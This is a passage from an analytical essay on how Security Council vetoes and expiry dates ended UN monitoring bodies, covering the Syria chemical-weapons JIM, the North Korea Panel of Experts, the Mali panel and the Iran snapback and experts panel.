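| Bolivia | No | No | Yes | No |
| Russia | No | No | Yes | No |
| **All 15 members (for–against–abstaining)** | 11–2–2 | 11–2–2 | 4–7–4 | 12–2–1 |

Ethiopia's position was the most consistent. It voted for the October rollover, but Alemu cautioned that the vote did not endorse the report in advance. In November he doubted whether the JIM had been ready to reach its conclusion. He supported the American draft because the United States had accepted amendments on that point, and he thought it unwise to blame any one state for the deadlock.

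Kazakhstan abstained in October because it saw no prospect of a solution that day. Its ambassador, Kairat Umarov, said reading the report had made him more convinced that the investigations should continue and that the JIM should follow its methodology strictly. He sympathised with some of Russia's concerns. On 16 November Kazakhstan was the only member to vote for both drafts, and the next day it offered to mediate.

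Egypt wanted better work at the sites as much as Russia did. It backed the October draft because that draft kept the JIM's renewal separate from its reports, and it abstained on both November drafts because they linked the two. It abstained on the American draft partly because that draft took note of the report's findings. Egypt's ambassador, Amr Aboulatta, said the members had turned the Council into a "media show", but he still believed a consensus was possible.

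All three voted for Japan's draft. The extra month would have allowed time to discuss the improvements they wanted, and those Russia wanted. But voting to keep the JIM committed them to less than it would have committed Russia to, because Russia, unlike them, could close the JIM alone.

### Russia's motive

Russia's critics thought it was protecting an ally. Haley argued that Russia had found no flaws in the JIM until the JIM blamed the Syrian government, though it had earlier blamed ISIL. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *UN Security Council Vetoes are Normalizing Chemical Warfare* (2017) dismissed the technical debate and warned that chemical warfare was gradually becoming normal. Global Issues' *Russian & US Vetoes Protect Client States* (2017) treated the October veto as an example of both powers using vetoes to protect client states. Russia maintained that it wanted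 an inquiry but would not renew a defective one.

Haley's charge was too sweeping, because Russia also criticised a finding that suited Damascus. On 16 November Nebenzia said the finding against ISIL at Umm Hawsh rested only on the group's earlier use of mustard, though he left out the JIM's evidence on the range and direction of the shells. Security Council Report noted that Russia had expressed strong reservations about the methods of both the JIM and the Fact-Finding Mission before the October vote, so it did not invent these objections in response to the Khan Shaykhun report.

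Russia's vote to renew the JIM in 2016 fits neither explanation well. The JIM had by then attributed three chlorine attacks to the Syrian government, so if Russia had been determined to close any inquiry that blamed its ally, it could have done so that year. The JIM had also already reported the limits of its remote investigations, so those limits alone cannot explain why Russia refused to renew it in 2017.

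In February 2017 the Council failed to adopt a draft to impose sanctions on those responsible for the chemical attacks. In April Russia vetoed a draft condemning the attack on Khan Shaykhun, months before the JIM reported on that attack (Security Council Report, *S/PV.7922*). The French ambassador, François Delattre, counted five Russian vetoes on Syria's chemical weapons in 2017, including the three on the JIM. The United States also struck Sha'irat in April without the Council's authorisation, and on 16 November Haley warned that it would do so again if necessary.

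Russia's veto could block Council sanctions but not American air strikes, and further findings against Damascus might have made such strikes easier to justify. This would help explain why Russia tolerated the JIM in 2016 but not in 2017. It also fits Nebenzia's repeated references to the Iraq war and his complaint on 17 November that a separate American proposal at the OPCW in The Hague would lead to an ultimatum to Syria. This explanation is an inference, since Nebenzia never gave it as his reason for closing the JIM.

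The October veto fits Russia's own explanation reasonably well. Russia asked for a two-week delay, the mandate had more than three weeks left, and Sanders-Zakre notes that Russia did not rule out changing its position once the JIM had reported. By 16 November the Council had received and discussed the report, so the timing objection no longer applied. Nebenzia now objected to the report itself, which he called "a complete shambles". He argued that an aircraft on the track recorded by American radar could not have dropped an unguided bomb on a town five kilometres to the side of that track. The JIM's weapons expert had thought such an attack possible under some flight conditions.

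Russia may have honestly rejected the JIM's findings, but it did little to win support for its alternative draft. Haley and Yelchenko both said Russia had held no negotiations on it. Nebenzia replied that Russian experts had met the Americans at least three times and that he had included several of their ideas. He also confirmed that Russia had said from the outset it would block the American draft because, in its view, the draft entrenched the JIM's errors.

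The veto of Japan's draft is the strongest evidence against Russia's explanation, because Russia would have given up very little by accepting it. An extra month would have kept the staff in place while the Secretary-General prepared proposals for reform, and Russia could have vetoed any longer extension in December. The JIM was unlikely to complete another major investigation in that time, since its report on Khan Shaykhun had come almost four months after the Fact-Finding Mission's report on the same attack.

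Nebenzia answered that even a short renewal would mean continuing "as if nothing had happened" after a fraudulent report. This position is coherent, but it concerns the verdict on Khan Shaykhun more than the quality of future investigations. A veto could prevent attribution in other cases, though it could not withdraw a report that the JIM had already published. Sweden's ambassador said about 60 alleged attacks were still under examination. The Fact-Finding Mission had already confirmed the use of sarin in one of them, at Lataminah on 30 March 2017.

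Russia probably did doubt the JIM's methods, and several other members shared some of those doubts. But its votes show that it preferred ending the inquiry to extending it, even for 30 days, with the findings against Syria left in place. A wish to protect its ally explains that preference better than a wish to improve the investigations.

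## Monitoring sanctions on North Korea: the Panel of Experts and the veto of March 2024

The Panel of Experts on North Korea was in its ninth year when the JIM closed in November 2017. Russia voted for every renewal of the Panel through 2023. The negotiation that failed in March 2024 differed from the one over Syria because the Panel monitored sanctions that had no expiry date. Russia asked the Council to put a time limit on the sanctions, so the members had to argue about the experts and the sanctions at the same time.

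### What the Panel did

Resolution 1718 imposed the first sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, and later resolutions added many more. The country may not export arms, coal, iron, lead, textiles or seafood, and the Council has capped its imports of crude oil and refined petroleum. In 2017, Resolution 2397 also required states to send home North Koreans earning money on their territory. According to the 1718 Committee's *Chair's statement* (2024), these are the most comprehensive UN sanctions in force. Their declared aim is a peaceful settlement through dialogue, in which North Korea would give up its nuclear weapons.

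The Panel investigated breaches, proposed names for the sanctions list and recommended better ways to apply the sanctions, as Davenport notes. Resolution 1874 allowed it up to seven members, and it later grew to eight. The Secretary-General appointed the experts, but governments customarily nominated the candidates. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council had a national on the Panel, as did Japan and South Korea, and the eighth expert came from another country. A Russian and a Chinese expert therefore sat on a body that investigated Russian and Chinese ships and companies.

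The experts had no access to North Korea and relied heavily on information from others. The Committee urged states to share any information they had about breaches, in confidence if necessary. States also had to report how they were carrying out each new resolution within 90 days of its adoption, but in March 2024 the chair complained that many still had not.

The Panel normally wrote two reports a year, a midterm and a final one. Each went first to the Committee, which discussed it, and then to the Council, which published it. The American draft of March 2024, for example, would have required the Panel to deliver its next final report to the Committee by 14 February 2025, according to the United Nations, and to the Council by 21 March, five weeks later. Committee members could use those weeks to argue with the experts about the text, but the Committee did not have to approve it.

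The Panel's final report (S/2024/215, 7 March 2024) documented ships, companies, thefts and missile tests over 615 pages. Vanessa Frazier, Malta's ambassador, told the Council that national authorities had used the Panel's reports to keep up with new methods of evasion (Permanent Mission of Malta to the UN, *Security Council adoption of the mandate renewal*, 2024). The reports mattered most to governments without large intelligence services, which had the same legal duty as the United States to apply the sanctions but far less information.

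### Tracing oil and stolen cryptocurrency

The Panel's work on oil combined observation with much estimation. Resolution 2397 allows North Korea to import 500,000 barrels of refined petroleum a year. By the end of September 2023, tankers registered in North Korea had made 87 delivery runs to the country's ports, according to a summary of the final report in *UN Panel of Experts* (2024) by 38 North, a website that analyzes North Korea. (38 North gives the cap in tons, but the resolution sets it in barrels.) The Panel judged that the country had probably imported two or three times that limit.

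It is easier to count tankers than to measure what they carry, because an image of a tanker at a terminal does not show how full it is. If the 87 runs brought in all the oil, the Panel's estimate implies average loads of roughly 11,500 to 17,200 barrels. Half the lower figure, about 5,750 barrels per run, would have been enough to use up the full year's allowance in nine months. The exact size of the breach was therefore uncertain, but only a large error in the estimate would mean that there was no breach.

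North Korea had probably exceeded the cap for the sixth year running. Fifty-five states called for action, but the Committee decides by consensus, and Russia and China blocked it. The Panel could report a breach but had no way to make the Committee respond.

The Panel was investigating 17 thefts of cryptocurrency in 2023, which may have brought North Korea $750 million. It estimated that 58 suspected attacks over six years had brought in about $3 billion. Some governments apparently estimated that such thefts supplied half of the country's foreign income. The Panel also recommended that the Council sanction the head of North Korea's intelligence agency. In an interview for NK News' *UN report calls for sanctioning North Korean spy chief to counter cybercrime*, the researcher Jenny Jun said the Panel had added nothing to what was already known about the thefts.

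Her criticism is reasonable for a specialist who already follows the private security firms and American indictments. It matters less to a government that needs a UN document before it can freeze an account. The experts knew least about what was happening inside North Korea. For example, they thought a new light-water reactor might be operating, and 38 North's reviewer felt there was much more they could not find out.

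### Earlier disputes over the reports

The unanimous renewals made relations between the Panel and the Council look better than they were. In 2011 China blocked publication of the Panel's annual report, which was then leaked. In 2018 Russia held up a midterm report over parts it disagreed with, and Nikki Haley, the US ambassador to the UN, accused Russia of pressing the experts to remove evidence of Russian breaches. The experts depended on the Council for their next contract, and the governments that had nominated them could make their views known.

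*Russian Veto Kills UN Body Monitoring North Korea Sanctions* (2024), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, accuses both Russia and China of violating the sanctions for years while obstructing the Panel's reporting. The foundation is a Washington think tank that campaigns for tough sanctions, and its account leaves little room for the possibility that the two states objected in good faith. But concern about the Panel's methods does not easily explain the obstruction in 2011 and 2018, because in both cases the objecting state had its own conduct or companies to protect.

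The experts also disagreed among themselves about whether the Panel had the authority to write reports on individual missile launches, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024). Ballistic missile launches are among the most visible breaches of the resolutions, so a Panel that did not report on them would have left out much of what it was supposed to monitor.

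For most of its existence, the Panel kept reporting despite pressure. It published 20 reports between 2010 and 2024, according to the first report from the group of states that replaced it, available from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China and Russia could delay a report or weaken a passage without having to decide whether they wanted to keep the Panel.

Russia's position began to change during the Panel's 2023 renewal. Davenport notes that Russia raised concerns about the Panel and tried to narrow its work, but then voted in favour. Russia and China had also blocked new Council resolutions on North Korean missile tests since 2022. 38 North's *After Russia's Veto* (2024) argues that Russia, and to some extent China, had already stopped complying with many of the sanctions, and that the veto was only the latest step in the sanctions regime's decline.

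### The Angara and the arms trade with Russia

In the second half of 2023 the Panel began to investigate arms shipments from North Korea to Russia, which was in the second year of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Buying arms from North Korea would breach sanctions that Russia had voted for. The Panel discussed two merchant ships, the Angara and the Maria, at length in the annexes to its final report.

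States told the Panel that the Angara was a known ammunition carrier. It had moved hundreds of 20-foot containers from the North Korean port of Rajin to Dunay in Russia. On 12 September 2023 it delivered 300 containers from Rajin to a Russian naval facility at Konyushkovo Bay. The Panel also released information indicating that the ship carried explosives and suggesting that the cargo then went by rail to a Russian military supply site near the Ukrainian front.

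Like the JIM at Khan Shaykhun, the Panel had to reason from indirect evidence, because nothing it had directly showed what was inside the containers. 38 North's reviewer acknowledged that the Panel had no irrefutable direct evidence of weapons, though he thought its report came very close to establishing that conclusion. A civilian explanation for the Angara's cargo would have to account for the type of ship, the naval dock and the military destination together. The main weakness was that some links in the evidence relied on information from governments, and those best placed to supply it probably included supporters of Ukraine.

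The experts later examined debris from a missile that had landed in the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv on 2 January 2024. In April, after the veto but before their mandate ended, they reported to the Council that it was a North Korean missile of the Hwasong-11 series, according to the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld. Russia and North Korea both denied any arms transfers.

### Five drafts in a month

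The United States was the penholder, the member that drafts the Council's resolutions on a subject, and led the negotiations on renewing the Panel. It circulated a first draft on 26 February 2024, two months before the mandate was due to end. Council members met to negotiate on 1, 7 and 14 March, and by then the United States had produced a second draft.

On 15 March the United States put a third draft under silence, a procedure in which a text counts as agreed unless a member objects before a deadline. China and Russia objected on 18 March. After separate talks with the Americans, they objected to a fourth draft on 21 March. The United States then put a fifth draft "in blue", in final form and ready for a vote, and scheduled the vote for 22 March. Shortly before the meeting it postponed the vote to allow more talks. Those talks produced no new text, and the Council voted on the same draft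 on 28 March.

The table sets out what members asked for and what the final draft contained, as Security Council Report describes them.

| Subject | Proposal | Final American draft |
|---|---|---|
| All sanctions on North Korea | Russia: they end after a year unless the Council renews them | No expiry date; the Council is prepared to review whether they remain appropriate by 30 April 2025 |
| Midterm report | China: drop it | The Panel still writes one, but it is confidential; the Panel briefs all UN members orally by 20 September |
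| Release of the Panel's reports | China: the Committee must endorse each report before the Council receives it | Not included |
| Committee's report to the Council | China: every 120 days instead of every 90 | Every 120 days |
| Reports on particular breaches | South Korea: state that the Panel may write them | The Panel keeps the Committee "informed" of breaches, with no request for reports |

Two of these proposals would have changed the balance of power on the Council. Because the Committee decides by consensus, an endorsement rule would have let any of its 15 members stop a report. China or Russia could then have blocked the official publication of a whole report instead of arguing with the experts over a passage about their own ships.

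Russia's proposal went further and would have put a one-year limit on the sanctions. Because they were open-ended, Russia could not lift them without the agreement of the United States, the United Kingdom and France. With the limit, it could have ended all of them in 2025 by vetoing their renewal. China supported the proposal. The United States offered a review in some of the same words, but the sanctions would have stayed in place if the review ended in disagreement.

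The concessions to China were more substantial. A confidential midterm report would have cut the Panel's published output by half. South Korea had wanted to settle the experts' internal dispute about missile launches. The United States first softened its proposal to encouragement, then removed the request for reports altogether. Frazier told the Council that most members had preferred a technical rollover and that keeping the midterm report confidential would greatly affect other UN members' ability to follow the subject. She and others accepted the text anyway to get an agreement.

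In 2017 Bolivia asked why the United States would force a vote on the JIM that it knew Russia would defeat. That complaint is weaker here, since the United States spent a month on the text, postponed the vote and gave up parts of the Panel's public role. It would not give up the open-ended sanctions, because it thought a year of reports was not worth the risk of losing the sanctions themselves, and most of the Council agreed.

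### The vote and the arguments

On 28 March, thirteen members voted for the draft, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. The American representative said that the Council had renewed the Panel unanimously for 14 years. She added that North Korea had sped up its weapons programmes over the previous year and had launched more ballistic missiles the week before.

Nebenzia, still Russia's ambassador, argued separately against the sanctions and the Panel. He said the sanctions had become detached from reality, placed a heavy burden on North Korea's people and had not achieved their aims. He accused the West of trying to strangle the country and wanted the Council to reconsider the measures every year. He said the Panel no longer did its job, had been "reduced to playing into the hands of Western approaches" and spread biased information. China also supported an annual review and asked the Council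 to take up a draft China had circulated in October 2021, which would have relaxed some sanctions on humanitarian grounds.

The Panel's own findings partly support the charge that the sanctions had failed. North Korea exceeded its oil cap year after year, stole large sums of foreign currency and was making more of its own missile equipment. 38 North's reviewer, who admired the Panel and condemned the veto, also concluded that the sanctions had reached a point of failure. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said in April that the sanctions had still "hampered" North Korea. The final report offers some evidence for this, because the Panel found that the country could not yet make everything it needed for its missiles. For example, it would need large amounts of solid propellant and probably still had to buy some of the ingredients abroad.

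The two sides disagreed partly about why the sanctions were failing. Nebenzia argued that pressure does not work on North Korea, while the Panel's supporters blamed states, including Russia and China, that broke the sanctions or refused to enforce them. If the supporters were right, the Council needed the experts more than before. Even if Nebenzia was right, the remedy was to change the sanctions, but his veto left them all in force and removed the experts who checked whether states obeyed them.

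A week earlier, the Committee's chair had presented the Council's side on the sanctions' burden to civilians. The Committee could exempt aid projects from the sanctions, and since 2018 it had approved 99 requests, the vast majority of those received. It could decide urgent cases in two working days. In December 2022 the Council had also exempted humanitarian payments and supplies from asset freezes in all its sanctions regimes. Some delays came from North Korea itself, whose pandemic restrictions were still holding up approved projects. These exemptions help aid agencies, but they don't help textile workers or fishing crews whose products nobody may buy. Russia's concern about the wider economic effect was therefore valid, but it applied to the sanctions rather than the Panel.

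The charge of bias is harder to judge. Five of the Panel's eight experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and South Korea, the five countries that issued a joint statement against the veto. The experts also relied on confidential information from states, which choose what to share. But Russia had accepted this arrangement in 14 renewals, had its own expert on the Panel, and was free to supply information about the Angara's cargo. In 2017 Nebenzia had attacked the JIM's findings in detail, down to the width of a ventilation shaft. Neither Davenport nor Security Council Report records a comparable objection to the Panel's findings on the arms shipments.

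Frazier agreed that the Council should discuss the sanctions and resume dialogue, but wanted those discussions kept separate from the renewal of an independent panel. Egypt had taken a similar position on the JIM when it asked the Council to separate the renewal from the content of the reports. This is sound advice for anyone who wants to protect a monitoring body, but it has little appeal for a permanent member, because the expiring mandate gives it leverage.

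### Why Russia ended the Panel

The five governments that opposed the veto were certain that Russia wanted to silence reporting on its own breaches while it sought weapons for its war (Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN, *Joint Statement Following Russia’s Veto of the Mandate Renewal*, 2024). They added that this was the second panel Russia had ended because of a growing military relationship with the government concerned. The first they had in mind was evidently the panel on Mali. They criticised China more briefly, for the signal its abstention sent.

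The timing fits their explanation well. In March 2023 Russia was already at war in Ukraine, at odds with the West on the Council and blocking new measures against North Korea, yet it voted to renew the Panel. In the months that followed, the arms shipments began and the experts started to trace them. The veto came three weeks after the date of their report describing the Angara. General hostility to the West does not easily explain why Russia changed its vote, because it was present at both votes.

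But silencing the Panel was probably not Russia's only aim. If the United States had accepted the one-year limit on sanctions, the Panel would have had another year to report on Russian purchases. Russia and China had also wanted to ease the sanctions for years before the arms trade began, as the Chinese draft of 2021 shows. Still, Russia may have asked for the time limit because it knew the United States would refuse, and no public evidence rules this out.

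The two aims were compatible, and Russia risked little by pursuing both. If the Council had accepted its proposal, Russia would have gained the power to end the sanctions a year later, and if the Council refused, Russia could close the Panel immediately. Closing the Panel was less valuable for North Korea, because the sanctions remained, but it gave Russia some relief from official scrutiny. The final report was already public, and intelligence services and independent researchers could still follow the ships, but experts whom Russia had helped to appoint would no longer report regularly on its conduct in the Council's name.

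China's abstention suggests that, unlike Russia, it was willing to accept a weaker and quieter Panel, or at least unwilling to take responsibility for ending it. China supported the time limit and had objected to two drafts, but it had also obtained concessions, including less frequent Committee reports, which were lost when Russia vetoed the draft resolution. Because Russia was ready to cast the veto, China did not have to choose between accepting the Panel and ending it.

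### After the veto

Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate whenever a permanent member casts a veto. The Assembly cannot overturn the veto, but the member has to explain it to the whole UN membership. At the debate on North Korea on 11 April, Russia announced that it would pursue its own draft to extend the Panel's mandate, according to Security Council Report's *May 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024). Nebenzia had earlier spoken of combining an extension with an update of the sanctions. American officials did not expect such a text to pass. On 17 April Thomas-Greenfield said in Seoul that she did not expect Russia to cooperate on any other solution either, and that the United States was looking at options inside and outside the UN.

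No draft resolution extended the Panel's mandate, and its experts stopped work on 30 April 2024 (Green, Gowan and Ungar, *Plugging a New Gap in Monitoring Sanctions on North Korea*, 2024). The next day, Thomas-Greenfield criticised Russia's veto in a statement on behalf of 50 states and the European Union (Security Council Report, *August 2024 Monthly Forecast*, 2024). In October 2024, 11 states set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to report on the same sanctions without a UN mandate.

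The Council now had to get its information elsewhere. When it met on 28 June 2024 to discuss arms transfers from North Korea, it heard from Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, and Jonah Leff, the head of Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons. According to UN News' *Top UN official calls for strict compliance with sanctions on DPR Korea*, Nakamitsu reminded states that the sanctions resolutions still bound them and cited the defunct Panel's final report. The Council was still relying on outside researchers on 30 April 2026, when its briefers were Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's political chief, and James Byrne of the Open Source Centre, a British non-profit that works from publicly accessible information.

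Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) summarises some findings from such groups. The Open Source Centre estimated that Russian ships had carried between eight and 11 million rounds of ammunition from North Korea since mid-2023. A research institute funded by the South Korean government counted 21,000 North Korean personnel sent to Russia by December 2025. South Korea is not a neutral observer, and estimates of ammunition based on ship movements have the same weakness as estimates of oil. Still, these findings fit the Panel's reading of the Angara's voyages much better than they fit the Russian and North Korean denials.

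The 1718 Committee survived the veto because it had no expiry date, and it still reports to the Council every 90 days. It has had trouble filling its chair, however. In 2025 Council members did not agree on committee chairs until May, when Greece became chair of the 1718 Committee. By August 2026 they had still not agreed on that year's committee chairs, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The vacancy came from that wider dispute, so it is not evidence of a separate Russian campaign against the 1718 Committee.

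When the Committee has no chair, the state holding the Council's monthly presidency can present the Committee's report. China, which had supported the annual time limit on the sanctions, held the presidency in May 2026, and Denmark held it in August. This arrangement keeps the meetings going, but a state that presides for only a month has little time to press governments for overdue reports or take up a suspected breach.

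Some Council members have called for the Panel's return. Restoring it would take nine votes and no veto. By August 2026 the Council was more divided over North Korea than in 2024. Russia signed a mutual defence treaty with North Korea in June 2024, and in April 2026 its defence minister reportedly travelled to Pyongyang to negotiate military cooperation for 2027 to 2031.

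## Expiry dates and other rules for what happens when the Council cannot agree

The default outcome is what happens to a body or measure if the Security Council adopts nothing. A veto helps whoever prefers that outcome. It helps those who want to close a body when its mandate is about to expire, and those who want to keep the body when its mandate has no expiry date.

The North Korea sanctions outlived the Panel because only the Panel had an end date. Russia asked for a time limit on the sanctions so that they too would end unless the Council agreed to renew them. South Korea's ambassador in Washington, Cho Hyun-dong, called the request irresponsible (Ji 2024, *Veto shows harms of North Korea-Russia alignment*).

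The effect of the default is clearest in the Council's votes on 30 August 2023 on two drafts about the Mali sanctions panel. France and the United Arab Emirates proposed renewing both the sanctions and the panel. Russia proposed renewing the sanctions for a year but dissolving the panel, according to Security Council Report's *Mali* (2023). The first draft won 13 votes, but Russia vetoed it. The Russian draft won only Russia's vote, according to Security Council Report's *S/2023/639* (2023).

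No other Council member voted for Russia's proposal to dissolve the Mali panel, but the panel closed anyway because its mandate was about to run out. The sanctions also lapsed, although both drafts would have kept them. The New Arab's *UN sanctions in Mali to end after Russia vetoes renewal* notes that the panel had reported earlier that month on the conduct of Mali's troops and their foreign security partners, widely understood to be Russia's Wagner mercenaries.

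### Four rules applied to the votes of 2017 and 2024

We can ask what the Council's last vote on the JIM and its vote on the Panel would have led to if the default had been different but each member's view of the body had stayed the same.

If opponents needed nine votes to close the body, the assumption most favorable to Russia would be that every member that did not vote for renewal would have voted to close it.

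A snapback restores something the Council has already ended or suspended. One state requests it, and it takes effect after a fixed period (30 days in the Iran resolution) unless the Council votes to prevent it. Opponents again need nine votes and no veto. This is a drawback for a monitoring body, which by then has stopped work and lost its staff.

Treaty organisations usually have no veto. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention decide matters of substance by consensus if they can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, so abstentions do not count.

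| Rule | What it takes | JIM, 17 November 2017 (12–2–1) | Panel, 28 March 2024 (13–1–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends unless renewed | Supporters need nine votes and no veto | 12 votes but a veto: closes | 13 votes but a veto: closes |
| Runs until the Council ends it | Opponents need nine votes and no veto | At most 3 votes: continues | At most 2 votes: continues |
| Snapback | Opponents need nine votes and no veto within 30 days | At most 3 votes: returns | At most 2 votes: returns |
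| Treaty body | Supporters need two-thirds of votes cast | 12 of 14 (86%): continues | 13 of 14 (93%): continues |

The two earlier votes on extending the JIM, both 11–2–2, give the same results. Russia had far too few votes to close either body under any rule except the one the Council had chosen.

An obvious weakness of the exercise is that the rule also affects whether a body is created in the first place. Russia voted for a one-year JIM in 2015 and might have vetoed a permanent one. Jean Galbraith, an American international lawyer, writes in *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (2015) that, more generally, members can be wary of letting resolutions pass because they are hard to undo. The treaty row has a further limit, since the voters would be the treaty's parties rather than the 15 Council members. However, the OPCW's member states did vote by the required majority in 2018 to task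 the organisation with attributing attacks in Syria.

### Why states insist on end dates

Expiry dates became common because of what happened in Iraq. The Council imposed a near-total trade embargo in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and in April 1991 it made lifting the sanctions depend on Iraq's disarmament. It set no end date, and the conditions were vague. Iraq had to complete "all actions contemplated" in the 1991 resolution, and a later resolution required it to have "cooperated in all respects". *Iraq twelve years of sanctions justified punishment or illegal treatment*, by GICJ, a group that campaigned against the embargo, complains that this made compliance a political decision.

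Any permanent member could keep the sanctions on Iraq in force by vetoing a resolution to lift them, even if the other 14 members wanted them lifted. In 2000, ten years after the sanctions began, the Jesuit magazine America blamed them for the premature deaths of hundreds of thousands of children. Many governments believed the highest estimates at the time, though surveys after 2003 did not support them. The Council lifted most of the sanctions only in May 2003, after the American-led invasion.

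David Caron, another American international lawyer, had pointed out in 1993 that a permanent member can use its vote to stop the Council from ending a measure as well as from starting one. He called this the "reverse veto". He proposed that a resolution include an easier voting rule for ending it, so that one permanent member could not keep it in force against the wishes of the rest.

The Council's simpler remedy was to start putting time limits on sanctions. In March 2001, for example, it limited some of its new measures on Liberia to a year. *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq* (Oette, 2002) already described the end of unlimited sanctions in the Council's practice. *Termination of sanctions* (Portela, 2025) says that expiry dates made sanctions easier to end and calmed fears that they would last for ever. The Global Observatory's *For More Effective Sanctions, Time to Examine Question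 of Termination* (2014) argues that sanctions should normally run in short cycles, but accepts open-ended ones where listed people and companies can have their cases reviewed fairly.

These are good arguments for time limits on an embargo, which can impoverish people who had no part in the offence. They are much weaker for a group of eight experts who write reports. A monitoring body can still outlive its purpose or do poor work, which is a reason to review it, but the review need not allow one state to end it.

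An expiry date reverses the problem Caron identified. Over Iraq, the United States could keep a measure in force alone, whereas an expiry date lets Russia end one alone. Caron's proposal would have prevented both. If a body could have been closed only by nine votes, and no member could have vetoed the closure, the JIM and the Panel would both have survived.

Galbraith considers a wider range of rules, which she calls trigger terminations. These clauses let someone other than the Council end all or part of a resolution. Each clause has to specify who may act, on what grounds, and how soon the termination takes effect. The power could go to two permanent members acting together, a majority of the Council, or the Secretary-General. Galbraith thinks the Council should use such clauses more often, but that most of them should require more than one state's action.

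If closing a body had required two permanent members to vote against renewal, the JIM and the Panel would have survived on the votes cast, because China abstained each time. But China knew that Russia would veto, and it might have voted differently if the outcome had depended on its vote. In September 2026, China joined Russia in vetoing the renewal of a panel on Iran.

### Inspectors with a mandate and no access

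The Council has also tried open-ended mandates. One was for the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which it created in 1991 to oversee the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Inspectors worked in Iraq for more than seven years. They left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq refused to let them return.

A year later the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, also without an expiry date. China, France and Russia abstained. Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC too. The Council's mandate for inspections remained valid, but no inspector from either commission worked in the country for almost four years, until November 2002.

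Iraq admitted the inspectors when the United States was threatening to invade and the Council had adopted a new resolution demanding access. The open-ended mandate was still useful, because UNMOVIC had hired and trained staff while it waited. Its inspectors resumed work in Iraq less than three weeks after the resolution. They left in March 2003, before the invasion, but their mandate continued until June 2007, when the Council voted to end it, with Russia abstaining. In those last four years UNMOVIC worked mainly from satellite images and its archives in New York.

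If a monitoring body has to enter a country to do its work, a permanent mandate helps little when the government keeps it out. It would have helped the JIM and the North Korea Panel more, because the JIM reached its findings without visiting the attack sites and the Panel never had access to North Korea. Both needed staff, laboratories and information from other states, which an open-ended mandate would have let them keep.

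### The snapback on Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to lift sanctions. Some negotiators worried that if Iran broke the deal, the Council would lack the votes to reimpose them, so they wanted a way to restore the old sanctions without a new vote.

Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously, allowed any of the seven states in the Iran nuclear deal to notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". As Galbraith explains, six earlier resolutions on Iran would apply again thirty days later unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them terminated. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution. The power lasted ten years, until 18 October 2025. If no state had used it by then, the old resolutions would stay terminated.

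France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice in late August 2025. South Korea, as the Council's president, then introduced a draft to continue the sanctions relief (Security Council Report, 2025). On 19 September the draft received four votes in favour, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, and nine against (Al Jazeera, *UN Security Council rejects resolution to extend Iran sanctions relief*). A week later a Russian and Chinese draft for a six-month extension failed by four votes to nine, with two abstentions (Scoop, *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions*, 2025). Both drafts fell well short of the nine votes they needed, so the Western members did not need to use their vetoes.

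The sanctions returned on 27 September, and the UN put the website and sanctions list of the Iran committee back online. Diplomats call it the 1737 Committee, after the 2006 resolution that created it. Russia and China accepted none of this. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, told the Council, according to RFE/RL (2025).

Russia and China made two main arguments, according to a UN account of a March 2026 meeting and the UN transcript of another. They said the United States had left the deal in 2018 and the three European states had repeatedly broken it, so none of them had the right to restore sanctions. They also said resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025, which ended the Council's involvement in the Iranian nuclear issue. France replied that the three states had followed the resolution's procedure exactly.

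The argument about the expiry date depends on whether the European notice was valid. If it was, the old resolutions came back three weeks before that date, and the expiry could not undo that. The wording of resolution 2231 also favours the Europeans on validity, because the notifying state only had to believe that there was a serious breach. Russia's complaint that states should not enforce a deal they have broken themselves is serious, but the resolution does not expressly set that condition and names no court or other body to decide the question.

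The legal argument mattered less than the practical one over who would run the committee. A year after its restoration, the committee had no chair and had not met once, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026). A procedural majority could not make the committee work, but it could keep Iran on the Council's agenda, because Russia and China have no veto over procedure. In March 2026 they objected to holding a meeting on Iran and lost by 11 votes to two, with two abstentions.

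The dispute spread to other committees. *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026) reported in August that members had yet to agree on any of the year's committee heads. The 1718 Committee therefore had no chair partly because of the snapback on Iran.

In April 2026 the UN Secretariat proposed eight experts for the panel, and China and Russia rejected all of them, diplomats told The National (*Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026). The snapback had restored the committee without an expiry date, but the panel's mandate was due to end in late September. On 17 September the United States put a one-year renewal to the vote. Eleven Council members supported it and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China vetoed it, and the panel closed without ever having had any members.

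Jennifer Locetta, the American representative, said the experts would have exposed banned defence cooperation between Iran and its partners, while Nebenzia said the draft had no legal basis. The United Kingdom said the sanctions still bound every UN member. According to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*, the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said on 1 October that Washington would form its own panel and invite other countries to join, but he did not explain how it would work.

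In September 2025 Behnam Ben Taleblu of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told RFE/RL that he would judge the snapback by whether the Western states managed to recreate a panel of experts. The snapback failed that test, but in the view of most Council members it did restore the sanctions, which an ordinary resolution could not have done. Sanctions can take legal effect without anyone's cooperation at the UN, but a panel needs members, and Russia and China could hold up every appointment. To protect a monitoring body, a snapback would also have to cover how its experts are appointed, who pays them and how long their mandate lasts.

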